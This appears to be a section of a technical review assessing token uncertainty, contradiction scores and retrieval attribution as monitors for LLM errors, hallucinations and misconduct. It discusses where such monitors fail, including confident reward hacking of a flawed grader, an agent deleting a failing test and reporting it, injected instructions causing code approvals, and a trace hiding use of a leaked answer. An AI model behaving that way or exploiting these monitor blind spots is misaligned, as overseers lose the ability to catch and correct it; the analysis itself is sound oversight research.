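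The researchers measured five signals, including entropy, the negative log-probability of the top token, and the margin between the top two tokens. They took the average and maximum of each signal over the first 128, 256, 400, 512, 1,024 or 2,048 tokens, and over the full trace. For each window, logistic regression predicted failure from the resulting ten numbers. The researchers removed everything after the final answer marker because failed traces are often longer, and the classifier might otherwise detect length. They compared the PR-AUC of each early window with that of the full trace.

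Of the 23 combinations of model and dataset, 14 showed committed failure and nine persistent uncertainty.

| Benchmark | Committed | Persistent |
|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (school maths) | 2 | 1 |
| MATH-500 (competition maths) | 7 | 3 |
| GPQA-Diamond (graduate-level science) | 3 | 3 |
| LiveCodeBench (programming) | 2 | 2 |

Four of the MATH-500 settings are difficulty levels for a single model, Gemma4-31B. The researchers separated them because the overall result seemed to mix the two kinds of failure. A model's failure type can also change with the task. GPT-OSS-20B was in the committed group on MATH-500 and LiveCodeBench but in the persistent group on GSM8K and GPQA-Diamond. An operator would therefore need labelled failures from each task to choose the best window.

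For Gemma4-31B on LiveCodeBench, PR-AUC was 0.430 with the first 256 tokens and 0.374 with the full trace. But for Llama-3.1-8B on MATH-500, PR-AUC rose from about 0.76 with 128 tokens to 0.82 with the full trace. Across the committed settings, stopping at the best window improved PR-AUC by an average of only 0.013 (95% interval 0.005 to 0.020). This is probably an overestimate, because the researchers chose the best of several windows on the same data they used to measure the benefit. In at least nine of the 14 settings, the interval for the benefit included zero.

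The study also reports that an early window beat the full trace in all 14 committed settings, as predicted. This is true by construction, because the study counted a setting as committed only if an early window did better.

Averaging could produce the same pattern even if the model never committed to an answer. Suppose mean entropy over the first 256 tokens is 0.2 bits higher in failed traces than in successful ones, and equal after that. Over 4,096 tokens, the difference in the mean shrinks to 0.0125 bits. A classifier that received both the early and full averages could still use the early difference. Forced answering, which *Reasoning Theater* used to find when a model settles on an answer, would test commitment more directly.

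The choice of settings also matters for risk monitoring. Thoria and colleagues excluded settings where fewer than 15% or more than 60% of answers were wrong and the uncertainty signals had an AUROC below 0.55. One excluded model had an AUROC of 0.40 on GPQA-Diamond, which is worse than guessing. Serious misconduct should be much rarer than 15%, so a monitor for it would have to work in the range where these signals were least reliable. Even for wrong answers, agreement among 15 sampled answers predicted failure far better than uncertainty in a single answer (PR-AUC of about 0.78 versus 0.42).

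### Confidence at later steps

A monitor that ranks cases well can still give misleading probabilities. If it is well calibrated, its probabilities match actual outcomes, so about 80% of the answers given 80% confidence are correct. Expected calibration error is the average gap between confidence and accuracy across groups of cases with similar confidence.

*Entropy Trajectory Shape Predicts LLM Reasoning Reliability* (Zhao, 2026) measured this error at successive reasoning steps for Qwen2.5-7B on 300 GSM8K problems. The study derived confidence from the average log-probability of the tokens in a step and compared it with whether the final answer was correct. The error rose from 0.186 at the first step to 0.312 at the eighth.

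The model may not have become more confident, though. At the first step, Zhao's formula for turning log-probabilities into confidence gave every problem a value between 0.802 and 0.818, while 63% of the final answers were correct. That gap alone explains an error of about 0.18. If confidence stayed near 0.81, an error of 0.312 means that about half of the solutions with an eighth step ended in a correct answer. Longer solutions may be wrong more often, and the formula doesn't adjust for that.

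The evidence for a steady rise is also weak. According to the text, the error increased at every step, which would give a rank correlation of 1, but the reported correlation is 0.27 and not statistically significant. Still, the finding suggests that an operator should recalibrate token confidence at different depths of reasoning rather than reuse a threshold from the first step.

### Doubt expressed in words

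When an interface returns no token probabilities, a monitor can look for doubt in the text. *SELFDOUBT* introduces a Hedge-to-Verify Ratio, which compares expressions of doubt in a trace with explicit attempts to check the work. A trace with six "maybe"s and one check should look worse than a trace with six of each.

Across seven models and three benchmarks, answers were correct 96% of the time when the trace contained no hedging. An operator could accept these answers immediately and apply the full SelfDoubt score only to the rest. This two-stage process was 90% accurate on the 71% of answers it accepted, and it needed no labelled examples from the task. On traces with hedging, the full score beat semantic entropy, which measures how much several sampled answers differ in meaning, with a tenth of the computation.

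SelfDoubt needs the whole visible trace but only searches it for certain expressions, so it takes far less compute than a monitor that reads the full trace. Its score also depends on the model's style, so a developer could lower the score by training the model to write "maybe" less often, without making the model's answers more accurate. Token probabilities don't depend on these particular words, although further training can change those probabilities too.

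### Entropy, hidden states and text on the same problems

*Confidence Without Cause* (Mishra, Sharma and Kumar, 2026) compared several of these inputs on the same physics problems. Each problem had four versions that differed only in a detail that software had proved irrelevant to the answer. One problem asked for the kinetic energy of a 2 kg object moving at 6 m/s and also gave the laboratory's floor area, which ranged from 10 to 80 m² across the versions. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct correctly answered 36 joules every time, but the probability it assigned to that answer was about 64% lower in the last version than in the first.

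A problem counted as sensitive if an irrelevant change lowered the probability of the right answer by at least 39%. The monitors predicted which problems were sensitive in a test set of 70 sensitive and 65 stable problems. The probe used the hidden state at the last token of the prompt, averaged over the four versions. The entropy monitor was a classifier trained on the same labels, with the entropy of the model's next-token distribution as its input.

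| Monitor | AUROC | Sensitive problems caught at a 10% false-positive rate | Brier score | Expected calibration error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden-state probe | 0.760 | 28.6% | 0.204 | 0.104 |
| Entropy | 0.727 | 35.7% | 0.214 | 0.091 |
| Nine features, including entropy | 0.705 | 14.3% | 0.229 | 0.106 |
| Words in the prompt | 0.651 | – | – | – |
| Classifier on the written reasoning | 0.599 | – | – | – |
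| Language-model judge, untrained | 0.480 | – | – | – |

The probe's AUROC was 0.033 higher than the entropy monitor's, but the 95% interval for the difference runs from −0.074 to +0.141, so the data don't show which is better. The comparison may also favour the probe, because Mishra and colleagues chose the best of 28 layers using the same problems.

At a 10% false-positive rate the order reversed, with the entropy monitor catching 25 of the 70 sensitive problems and the probe 20. The order at one threshold can differ from the AUROC order because AUROC averages over all thresholds. A difference of five problems is too small to show which monitor is better, and both missed most of the 70.

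The two measures of calibration also disagree. The Brier score is the average squared difference between the predicted probability and the outcome, which is 1 for a sensitive problem and 0 for a stable one. Predicting 0.8 for a sensitive problem contributes 0.04, and always predicting 0.5 gives a score of 0.25. The probe had the better Brier score, which rewards separating sensitive problems from stable ones as well as calibration, but the entropy monitor's probabilities were slightly closer to the observed frequencies. This weakens Mishra and colleagues' suggestion that the probe's advantage is its calibrated probabilities.

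Entropy is computed from the model's final hidden state, so it can't contain information that the complete hidden states lack. But a probe has to learn what matters in thousands of numbers from only 134 training problems, while entropy is a single relevant number. The set of nine features did worse than entropy alone, which also suggests there was too little data to learn from a larger input. A probe trained to predict whether the answer would be correct reached an AUROC of 0.766 on this task, so sensitivity to irrelevant details overlaps heavily with ordinary difficulty.

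The low scores for text are weak evidence against monitors that read the full trace. Mishra and colleagues measured sensitivity immediately after the prompt, before the model wrote any reasoning. The probe and the entropy monitor had access to the model's computation at that point. The reasoning was written later, and there was no reason to expect it to mention a change in probability. The words of the prompt predicted sensitivity better than the reasoning did. The language-model judge also had no labelled examples of sensitivity, which is largely specific to each model. Of the 70 problems in the full set that were sensitive for Qwen, only 25 were also sensitive for Llama-3.1-8B.

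### Wrong answers and deliberate misconduct

None of these experiments shows that token uncertainty predicts deliberate misconduct. Five of the six studies label wrong answers or faulty reasoning, and the physics study labels changes in confidence. Other researchers have tested entropy alone as a signal of sycophancy, the tendency to tell users what they want to hear. But a sycophantic answer need not involve a plan to deceive.

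Closer evidence from Oldfield and colleagues' experiments is discouraging. The answer margin trailed a trained monitor by 0.38 AUROC at detecting code approvals caused by an injected instruction, so it scored at most 0.62.

Uncertainty tracks mistakes because a model that lacks the knowledge to answer often spreads its probability over several continuations. But a model that has learned to cheat may do so without this uncertainty. The model in Anwar and colleagues' maths experiment ended up exploiting the flawed grader almost every time, so its next answer would almost certainly do the same. An agent that deletes a failing test could likewise assign a probability near 1 to every token of the command. A monitor that treats confidence as a sign of safety would pass both, and SelfDoubt's rule for accepting answers would pass a deceptive trace written without hedging. Honest work on hard problems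 would also raise false alarms.

Uncertainty might still help when the model is about to choose between acceptable and unacceptable behaviour. Suppose a model refuses a request half the time, and its first word determines whether it refuses. The entropy at that word will be high, but the model computes the probabilities before it picks the word, so the entropy is the same whether it then refuses or complies. A monitor could use the entropy to find the decision, but would need the text or a later hidden state to tell whether the model refused.

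## Contradiction scores between reasoning steps and answers

A contradiction score compares two passages, such as a reasoning step and an answer, and measures how consistent they are. Token probabilities measure only how likely the model was to produce each token. Most research on contradiction scores is about detecting hallucinations, which are fluent statements that are false or that the available evidence doesn't support.

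### How a classifier's output becomes a score

The comparison relies on natural language inference, the task of deciding whether one passage (the premise) entails another (the hypothesis), contradicts it or is neutral to it. The premise "The museum closed for good in March" entails "The museum is no longer open", contradicts "The museum is open today" and is neutral to "The museum had a café". A classifier trained on labelled pairs gives each relation a probability.

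*SelfCheckGPT* (Manakul, Liusie and Gales, 2023) uses such a classifier to compare a model's answer with other answers from the same model. The method asks the same question several more times and compares each sentence of the original answer with every new answer. If the model knows a fact, its answers should agree on it. The classifier produces a raw number for each relation, and the method uses only those for entailment ($z_e$) and contradiction ($z_c$):

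$$P(\text{contradict}) = \frac{e^{z_c}}{e^{z_e} + e^{z_c}}.$$

The sentence's score is the average of this value over the new answers. Suppose the doubtful sentence is "The observatory opened in 1974", and the model answers the question three more times.

| New answer | Entails | Neutral | Contradicts | Contradiction score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gives 1974 | 0.90 | 0.08 | 0.02 | 0.02 |
| Gives 1981 | 0.02 | 0.08 | 0.90 | 0.98 |
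| Gives no date | 0.06 | 0.90 | 0.04 | 0.40 |

The average is 0.47. The answer without a date is no evidence against 1974, but it contributes 0.40 because the formula ignores the neutral class and compares only the two small remaining probabilities. Averaging the classifier's original contradiction probabilities would give 0.32. So a true sentence can look doubtful if many new answers leave out a detail.

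### RACE and the reasoning behind an answer

A model can reach the same answer through conflicting reasoning. In *Joint Evaluation of Answer and Reasoning Consistency for Hallucination Detection*, Wang, Su and colleagues (2026) asked a 7-billion-parameter reasoning model which city is home to the multinational company that Robert Smith founded. Three of its four answers were New York, but the traces behind them involved three different companies: Smith & Nance, Ogilvy and Smith Barney. The New York answer was a hallucination, and comparing the answers alone would probably miss it.

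Their detector, RACE, takes one main response and five further samples. An 8-billion-parameter language model, the extractor, first reduces each trace to the steps that lead to the answer. RACE then adds up four scores with equal weight:

- Reasoning consistency is how strongly the steps of the main trace contradict the sampled traces.
- Answer uncertainty is the entropy of the sampled answers after RACE has grouped those with similar meanings.
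- Reasoning-answer alignment is the average token entropy when the extractor has to produce each sampled answer from the main trace's steps. High entropy suggests that the reasoning doesn't support the answers.
- Internal coherence is the share of named people, places and organisations in the original trace that don't appear in the extracted steps. A high share suggests a lot of speculation.

For each step $j$ of the main trace, RACE averages the classifier's contradiction probability over the sampled traces. If $d_j$ is that average and $w_j$ is the step's weight, reasoning consistency is

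$$S = \sum_j w_j d_j.$$

Each step's weight depends on how strongly the extractor attends to it when processing the answer. If two steps have weights of 0.7 and 0.3 and average contradiction probabilities of 0.6 and 0.1, the score is 0.45.

RACE uses a contradiction classifier only in its reasoning consistency score, which compares reasoning traces with each other. Only its alignment score compares reasoning with answers, and that score measures entropy.

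Wang and colleagues tested RACE with seven reasoning models on four question-answering datasets. Another language model labelled each answer by comparing it with a reference. RACE had a higher AUROC than the best answer-only detector in 27 of the 28 model-dataset combinations. Its average lead was 0.030 and its largest was 0.063. The exception was QwQ-32B on the reading-comprehension dataset SQuAD, where semantic entropy led by 0.029. The best answer-only detector varied between combinations, so an operator who had to pick one in advance would gain more than 0.030 on average by switching to RACE.

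The table shows what each part contributed on HotpotQA, a dataset of questions that require several facts, averaged over five models.

| Part of RACE | AUROC on its own | Loss when removed |
|---|---|---|
| Reasoning consistency | 0.773 | 0.026 |
| Answer uncertainty | 0.756 | 0.009 |
| Reasoning-answer alignment | 0.685 | 0.005 |
| Internal coherence | 0.555 | 0.003 |
| All four | 0.790 | – |

Reasoning consistency alone came close to the full score, but only with extraction. On the original traces, the same comparison had an average AUROC of only 0.619, probably because a classifier trained on short pairs of sentences performs worse on long, exploratory text.

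A language model also has to read every trace in full to do the extraction, so RACE doesn't avoid the main computational load of a full-trace reader. Wang and colleagues didn't test whether a language model of the same size could do as well by reading the trace and judging it directly.

Tuning the four weights on a fifth of the data raised AUROC by between 0.004 and 0.045. Answer uncertainty received only 3% to 13% of the total weight. Its entropy can be greater than 1, while a contradiction probability can't, so the small weight may offset the larger numbers and doesn't show that answer uncertainty is unimportant.

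### The cost of sampling

With an 8-billion-parameter model on one GPU, a single response took an average of 30.9 seconds, and the main response plus five samples took 43.3 seconds. Extraction and scoring added 2.9 seconds, for a total increase of 49%. The increase is small because the GPU generated all six responses in parallel. Six responses still contain roughly six times as many tokens as one, so on a server already running at full capacity, they would probably take closer to six times as much server time. Wang and colleagues report in the paper's 2025 version that accuracy kept improving up to about 11 samples.

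An operator could avoid this by comparing each step of a single trace with that trace's own answer. None of the studies in this section reports how well such a score works by itself. False alarms could be a serious problem if one contradiction were enough to raise an alarm. If each step had an independent 2% chance of being wrongly flagged as a contradiction, a sound trace of 50 steps would trigger an alarm 64% of the time.

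### Rationales that start from the answer

RACE's results suggest that disagreement between samples of reasoning is a useful warning, but Bhatt (2026), in *Predictive Coding and Information Bottleneck for Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models*, found no such benefit from comparing rationales. Bhatt's detector checks answers that a model gives from a supplied document. It combines several signals, including:

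- uptake, which is how much the document changes the probability of the answer;
- stress, which is how much the classifier's verdict on a claim changes when a model paraphrases the claim;
- conflict, which is the highest probability that a paraphrased claim contradicts the original answer;
- rationalization, which is the word overlap between several explanations of why a claim is true.

The overlap between two explanations is the number of distinct words they share divided by the number of distinct words that appear in at least one of them. If each has 20 distinct words and they share 10, the overlap is 10/30, or about 0.33.

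On 200 examples, half of them hallucinations, a fixed formula reached an AUROC of 0.802. A trained classifier reached 0.827 with the basic signals and 0.867 with three additional ones. The most useful signal was a version of uptake that gives more weight to answers with many names and numbers. Rationalization did not distinguish hallucinations from correct answers. Bhatt gives no separate AUROC for conflict, so its contribution is unclear. A faithful paraphrase shouldn't contradict the original, so conflict can help only if the model changes the meaning of false claims more often than true ones.

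With 100 examples of each class, an AUROC near 0.83 has a margin of error of about 0.06, so even the gain from the additional signals is uncertain. Bhatt compares the detector's AUROC with the accuracy of Lynx, a 70-billion-parameter language model trained to judge such answers, but these are different measures. The detector's accuracy was 81.5%, compared with 87.4% for Lynx on the full benchmark. The claimed time of 5 milliseconds per query presumably covers only the final classifier, because a language model must first write the paraphrases and explanations.

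Bhatt's rationales probably didn't help because of how the model was prompted. The method asks the model why a claim is true, and a model that accepts a false claim can defend it the same way every time. RACE starts each sample from the original question, so the model has to find an answer again and may reason differently. Bhatt also measured shared words, which can miss the contradictions RACE looked for, since two explanations can share most of their words and still disagree about a date.

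### SelfCheckGPT on different tasks

*OpenHalDet* (Li, Fang and colleagues, 2026) compared 16 hallucination detectors on 17 datasets, using the same responses for each detector. SelfCheckGPT with the contradiction classifier (SelfCheckGPT-NLI) received five extra samples per question. The table compares its AUROC with that of three other detectors, averaged over four models with 3 to 14 billion parameters. Word overlap measures how similar the sampled answers' wording is. Perplexity measures how improbable a single answer's tokens are. The probe, SAPLMA, reads hidden states and was trained on 60% of each dataset.

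| Task | SelfCheckGPT-NLI | Word overlap | Perplexity | Trained probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Question answering | 0.67 | 0.64 | 0.70 | 0.78 |
| Answers from retrieved documents | 0.67 | 0.56 | 0.69 | 0.75 |
| Summaries | 0.63 | 0.56 | 0.58 | 0.63 |
| Maths | 0.72 | 0.74 | 0.71 | 0.78 |
| Science theorems | 0.53 | 0.67 | 0.59 | 0.74 |
| Code | 0.58 | 0.64 | 0.61 | 0.67 |
| Tool use | 0.64 | 0.64 | 0.77 | 0.89 |
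| Multilingual questions | 0.68 | 0.62 | 0.70 | 0.69 |

The contradiction classifier was better than word overlap where answers were mostly prose, but worse on maths, science and code. It was trained on ordinary sentences, so it may not detect that two formulas conflict or that two differently written programs do the same thing.

Perplexity beat SelfCheckGPT-NLI in six of the eight categories and needed no extra samples. The perplexity figures for Qwen3-8B may contain an error, because they are identical to another detector's in four categories. Leaving that model out doesn't reverse any of the six results. The probe did at least as well as SelfCheckGPT-NLI in every category, but it used labelled examples and SelfCheckGPT-NLI did not. The probe's lead was largest on tool use, the category closest to monitoring an agent, although the labels there mark incorrect tool calls, not misconduct.

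### Removing cues from the final answer

A detector that receives the reasoning may still rely mostly on the final answer. *Sanity Checks for Long-Form Hallucination Detection* (Zollicoffer, Vu and colleagues, 2026) tests for this with two controls. FORCE replaces every final answer with the correct one in a standard format, and REMOVE deletes the steps that contain the answer. Both leave the rest of the reasoning unchanged.

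Suppose a trace calculates 16 − 7 = 8 and ends with "Final Answer: 8". FORCE changes the last line to "Final Answer: 9", and REMOVE deletes it. The faulty subtraction remains and the response is still labeled incorrect, so a detector that evaluates the reasoning should again give it a high score.

They tested eight detectors, including RACE and a contradiction score based on natural language inference, on ten sampled traces per problem from each of five models. They also introduced TRACT, a detector that combines 11 simple features of the wording without using a language model or contradiction classifier. The features include how often the model asks itself questions, whether words such as "maybe" become more frequent, how irregular the step lengths are, and how much vocabulary the samples share midway and in the last step.

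Each cell below shows the AUROC under FORCE, followed by the AUROC under REMOVE, both averaged over the five models.

| Benchmark | Contradiction score | RACE | TRACT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tracking swapped objects | 0.53 / 0.53 | 0.52 / 0.58 | 0.64 / 0.64 |
| GPQA-Diamond | 0.48 / 0.48 | 0.43 / 0.52 | 0.68 / 0.69 |
| MATH-500 | 0.68 / 0.68 | 0.58 / 0.70 | 0.72 / 0.74 |
| CausalT5K (claims about causes) | 0.50 / 0.51 | 0.59 / 0.59 | 0.65 / 0.65 |

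The contradiction score varied little with the treatment of the answer, but it was close to chance on every benchmark except MATH-500. RACE depended much more on that treatment. For Gemma-3-27B on GPQA-Diamond, RACE's AUROC was 0.59 under REMOVE but 0.24 under FORCE, so under FORCE it usually ranked incorrect responses as safer than correct ones. When Zollicoffer and colleagues revealed GPQA-Diamond traces one step at a time, RACE's score changed most when the final answer appeared, while the contradiction score changed during the early steps and then levelled off.

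These results weaken the claim that RACE evaluates reasoning, but the test conditions were also less favourable to it. Wang and colleagues set the temperature, which controls how random the model's choices are, to 1.0, while Zollicoffer and colleagues set it to 0.3. Samples differ less at a low temperature, so there are fewer contradictions to find. Zollicoffer and colleagues also used maths and science tasks instead of factual questions.

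Some of the other results follow from the design. A detector that counts how often the same answer appears must score exactly 0.50 under FORCE, because FORCE makes every answer identical. This score confirms that the detector uses only the answer, as intended. TRACT deletes announcements of the answer before it calculates any features, so its stability is weak evidence that it evaluates reasoning.

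REMOVE may also leave the answer in the trace, because a maths trace usually states its result in the last calculation, before the line that announces it. Semantic entropy, which is meant to compare answers, still reached 0.77 and 0.80 for two models on MATH-500 under REMOVE. TRACT could also benefit from these remaining answers when it compares the vocabulary of the last steps. The features that compare vocabulary between samples had an AUROC of 0.80 on MATH-500 by themselves, so part of TRACT's remaining performance under the controls may come from agreement about the answer.

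Cues in the answer are still useful for predicting errors. On unmodified traces, adding the rate of repeated answers to TRACT improved its AUROC in 19 of 20 combinations of model and benchmark, while adding the contradiction score improved it in only 10. An operator who only wants to catch wrong answers has little reason to avoid these cues. They are much less useful for detecting misconduct, because the problem is how the model reached its answer, which may be correct or the same in every sample.

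### Errors and misconduct without a contradiction

If a model has learned a false date, it may give that date in every sample, along with reasoning consistent with it. The contradiction score will then be low, and more samples won't reveal the error. Detecting it requires an outside source, such as a retrieved document.

A harmful plan can also be consistent. An agent may write that it will delete a failing test, delete it, and report that it did so. Nothing in this trace is contradictory, so a monitor that relies on contradiction scores would rate this agent safer than an honest one that changed its mind about how to fix the program. A monitor that reads the full trace could recognise the plan from its content.

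Contradiction scores are better suited to cases where the trace and the outcome diverge, such as when a model writes that it should refuse a request and then complies. In the closest test, a maths experiment by Ferreira and colleagues, a mismatch between the last calculation and the answer was a good sign that a hint had changed the answer. But that check compared numbers, and a similar check was much weaker on common-sense questions. A language classifier could also miss contradictions that can only be found by counting or calculating. For example, a monitor has to count words to detect the broken word limits in Yan and Hewitt's experiment.

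Corrected mistakes cause the opposite problem, false alarms. If a trace names Sydney as the capital of Australia, then corrects this to Canberra and answers "Canberra", comparing every step with the answer will flag a contradiction in a correct response. RACE reduces these false alarms by instructing its extractor to ignore irrelevant exploration and backtracking. But its internal coherence score then counts "Sydney" as a name missing from the extracted steps, which raises the risk score again. For a safety monitor, the discarded text may also be the most important part of the trace. A model might write that it could copy a leaked answer but shouldn't, then give that answer with an innocent derivation. The extracted steps could contain only the derivation, which agrees with the answer.

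## Overlap between retrieved documents and what the model used

Retrieval-augmented generation gives a monitor an outside source for catching errors that a model makes consistently. A search system adds passages related to the user's question to the prompt, and the model is meant to base its answer on them, often with citations. The model can still ignore or misread the passages, or cite one that had nothing to do with what it wrote.

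Attribution means estimating which input caused which output. *Attributing Response to Context* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes cited passages that support an answer from those that caused it. If a model answers from memory and then cites a passage that happens to agree, the passage supports the answer but didn't cause it.

### Comparing citations with influence

"Attribution overlap" is a working term here, not an established name. If $C$ is the set of documents the answer cites and $I$ is the set that influenced it, the overlap is

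$$\frac{|C \cap I|}{|C \cup I|}.$$

If an answer cites documents 1 and 4, but documents 1 and 2 drove it, the overlap is one in three.

In this example, the answer cites document 4 even though that document didn't influence it, and leaves out document 2, which did. A monitor looking for hidden influence should give more weight to document 2, but the overlap counts both mismatches equally. The overlap also depends on the cutoff for counting a document as used, because influence is a matter of degree. If documents 1 and 2 have influence scores of 0.6 and 0.3, a cutoff of 0.5 excludes document 2 and raises the overlap to one in two.

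### Measuring influence by removal or attention

The most direct way to measure a passage's influence is to remove it. Li and colleagues' method, ARC-JSD, keeps the model's original answer fixed and runs the model over it again with one sentence of the retrieved text missing. At each token $r_j$ of the answer, it compares the model's next-token probabilities with and without sentence $c_i$, and then adds up the differences:

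$$\mathrm{score}(c_i) = \sum_j \mathrm{JSD}\big(P(r_j \mid \text{all sentences}) \,\|\, P(r_j \mid \text{all except } c_i)\big).$$

The Jensen-Shannon divergence (JSD) is 0 for identical distributions and at most 1 bit. If there are only two possible tokens and the sentence raises the probability of one from 0.1 to 0.9, the divergence is 0.53 bits.

Li and colleagues tested four models with 1.5 to 9 billion parameters on three question-answering datasets. ARC-JSD's top-ranked sentence matched the labelled source sentence more often than those of three other attribution methods, by about 10.7% on average. But the labels mark the sentence a reader would need to answer the question, so the test measures whether a sentence supports the answer more than whether it caused the model to give that answer. Removal can also miss duplicated evidence, because if two documents state the same fact, removing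 either may change very little, making both look unimportant.

The method runs the model once for every sentence. Questions in MuSiQue, one of the datasets, come with 94 sentences on average, so each answer needs about 95 runs. A language model could read the same documents and answer in one run.

Attention weights can be collected without extra runs of the model. At each token, every attention head spreads a total weight of 1 over the tokens so far. The simplest version of the method in *AggTruth* (Matys, Eliasz and colleagues, 2025) adds up the weight that each head puts on the retrieved passage. For Llama-2-7B, this gives 1,024 sums per token. The method averages these sums over windows of eight tokens, and logistic regression uses the averages to predict whether a window contains a hallucination. Other versions measure how evenly a head spreads its weight over the passage, or how much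 the heads differ from each other.

After training on question answering, the simplest version reached an AUROC of 0.723 on a second question-answering dataset and 0.670 and 0.710 on two sets of summaries. A classifier on one layer's hidden states scored 0.717, 0.625 and 0.629 on the same three datasets. However, Matys and colleagues used the test results to choose how to select attention heads. With all heads included, the AUROC on the first set of summaries falls from 0.670 to 0.582, below the hidden-state classifier's 0.625. Attention weights are also unavailable in flash-attention, a faster way of computing attention. Even when they are available, a large weight on a passage doesn't prove that the passage changed the output.

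### Splitting each token's probability among seven sources

*TPA* (Lu, Lu and colleagues, 2025) divides the probability of each token in an answer among seven sources. Attention draws on four of them: the user's question, the retrieved text, the earlier part of the answer and the most recent token. The other three are the initial embedding; the feed-forward layers, which hold much of what the model learned in training; and the final normalisation step, which rescales the last hidden state before the output layer.

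The method takes the hidden state before and after each component and applies the output layer to both, much as the logit lens does with latents. This gives two probabilities for the token that the model wrote, and the difference is the component's contribution. Each component starts where the previous one ended, so the contributions add up to the final probability:

$$P_{\text{final}} = \Delta P_{\text{embedding}} + \sum_{l}\left(\Delta P^{(l)}_{\text{attention}} + \Delta P^{(l)}_{\text{feed-forward}}\right) + \Delta P_{\text{normalisation}}.$$

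The attention term then has to be split among its four sources. If $z_h$ is the amount that head $h$ adds to the token's score before the scores become probabilities, the head's share is

$$\Delta P_h = \Delta P_{\text{attention}} \cdot \frac{e^{z_h}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}},$$

and the method divides this share in proportion to the head's attention weights. Suppose a layer's attention raises a token's probability from 0.10 to 0.30, and its two heads add 1 and 0 to the score. Their shares of the 0.20 increase are 0.146 and 0.054. If the first head puts 80% of its weight on the retrieved text and the second 10%, the retrieved text gets about 0.12 of the increase.

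The individual shares can be wrong even when their total is exact, because any way of dividing the attention term would give the same total. For example, when attention raises a token's probability, the exponential gives every head a positive share, even a head that lowered the token's score.

Lu and colleagues average the seven contributions separately for 18 parts of speech, which gives 126 features that an ensemble of decision trees uses to make the final prediction. A model can write "the" without help from the documents, but a name or number with little contribution from them is more suspicious. Compared with averaging over all tokens, this grouping raised F1 by 1.8 to 4.6 points on RAGTruth, a set of answers with human labels for hallucinations.

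The table compares the method's F1 with the best score from any other method that uses the model's internals and the best from four 2023 and 2024 systems that use a language model to check the answer against the documents. Dolly has only 100 responses per model. Its AUROC column includes an impossible negative value, so F1 is the safer measure.

| Benchmark and model | TPA | Best other internal method | Best language-model reader |
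|---|---|---|---|
| RAGTruth, Llama-2-7B | 0.724 | 0.719 | 0.707 |
| RAGTruth, Llama-2-13B | 0.798 | 0.773 | 0.734 |
| RAGTruth, Llama-3-8B | 0.784 | 0.780 | 0.581 |
| RAGTruth, Mistral-7B | 0.870 | 0.800 | – |
| RAGTruth, Qwen3-8B | 0.601 | 0.549 | – |
| Dolly, Llama-2-7B | 0.753 | 0.783 | 0.667 |
| Dolly, Llama-2-13B | 0.808 | 0.760 | 0.600 |
| Dolly, Llama-3-8B | 0.753 | 0.710 | 0.525 |

Claude Opus 4.6, a newer reader, does much better than those in the last column. Lu and colleagues used it to label answers they generated with Qwen3-8B, because RAGTruth has none from that model. To check the labels, they also ran Claude on 450 Llama-2-7B responses that people had annotated, where it reached an F1 of 0.83. The decision trees, trained on labelled examples, reached 0.724 on RAGTruth's Llama-2-7B responses. The two test sets may not be identical, but the difference suggests that a strong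 full-text reader would beat this method without any training on the task.

Extracting the method's features took about 20 seconds per response on one GPU, although a version that processes all tokens at once should be faster. An operator would also have to train a new classifier for each model. In Llama-2-7B, a large contribution from the final normalisation to numbers was a sign of hallucination, but in Llama-2-13B it was a sign of a correct answer. Lu and colleagues suggest that larger models use normalisation differently. The reversal could also come from the measurement, which applies the output layer to intermediate vectors without the normalisation that usually comes first.

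### Tracing each part of an answer to its sources

Attribution can also be used to choose which text a second model should read. *Detecting Hallucinations in Retrieval-Augmented Generation via Semantic-level Internal Reasoning Graph* (Hu, Li and colleagues, January 2026) introduced a detector that uses it for this. The detector sends each answer token's score backwards through the network, dividing it among the inputs at every layer so that the total stays constant. It then splits the documents and the answer into fragments, ignoring words that only connect ideas, and builds a graph linking each fragment of the answer to the earlier fragments that contributed most to it.

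A small text classifier checks whether each answer fragment agrees with its linked sources. If the share of doubtful fragments exceeds a threshold, the detector flags the whole answer. Hu and colleagues observed that hallucinated fragments depended more on the model's own earlier sentences and less on the documents. They also tested the links by blocking fragments, and blocking those with the highest estimated influence changed the output most.

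On Llama-7B's RAGTruth answers, the detector's F1 was 0.766. Prompted readers scored 0.622 (Llama-7B) and 0.519 (GPT-3.5-turbo), and two fine-tuned 7-billion-parameter readers scored 0.636 and 0.619. About half of the answers contained hallucinations, so flagging every answer would have scored 0.680, more than any of the four readers. Beating such weak readers is little evidence of how the detector compares with a current reader.

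On Llama-13B's answers, the detector scored 0.818, but the comparison with other methods may be invalid because the methods may have been scored on different target classes. The data contain 399 hallucinated and 590 correct answers. SelfCheckGPT's reported precision of 43.01% and recall of 89.47% are possible only if the target class is hallucinated answers. If the target were correct answers, SelfCheckGPT would have had to select 1,227 answers, more than the 989 in the data. However, Hu and colleagues describe their own detector's recall in terms of correct answers. If their main results also use correct answers as the target, the comparison favours their detector, because calling every answer correct would score 0.747 on that target, while calling every answer hallucinated would score only 0.575 on SelfCheckGPT's.

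Neither of the other two studies compares its detector with a language model that reads the text. Matys and colleagues use GPT-4o only to label hallucinations, and Li and colleagues use GPT-4.1 mini only to check whether answers match the reference. The only text-based method compared with AggTruth is a natural language inference score from an earlier paper. On one question-answering dataset, that score reached an AUROC of 0.649, and AggTruth's simplest version reached 0.660.

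### When the model already knows the document

If a retrieved document was in a model's training data, the model can recite the content from memory, and its answer will match the document as well as if it had used it. Yu, Xing and colleagues (2026) point out in *The Attribution Blind Spot* that nobody can distinguish the two cases using only the output. If the model gives the same answer when the document is removed, it could have answered from memory, but it may still have used the document when it was there.

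Yu and colleagues ran each of nine models on 250 short passages, with and without the passage as context, and took the difference in the last token's hidden states between the two runs at 10 to 23 layers. At each layer, they kept only the position along the direction in which these differences varied most. They then used logistic regression to predict whether the passage had been in the training data.

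This comparison reached an AUROC of 0.71 to 0.95, depending on the model. Standard methods based on how probable the model finds the passage scored 0.55 to 0.60. Comparing the text and token probabilities of outputs with and without the passage averaged 0.58, also little better than chance. The hidden-state signal mostly persisted when the unseen passages covered topics similar to the seen ones.

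The "seen in training" label is questionable, however. The seen passages came from Wikipedia before March 2017 and the unseen ones from after February 2018. The nine models came out years later, so their training data probably included many of the "unseen" passages too. The classifier may be detecting a passage's age, and matching passages by topic wouldn't rule that out. On another dataset, MIMIR, the method scored 0.48 to 0.55. Yu and colleagues attribute this to the seen and unseen texts having different origins, but that should make the two groups easier to separate.

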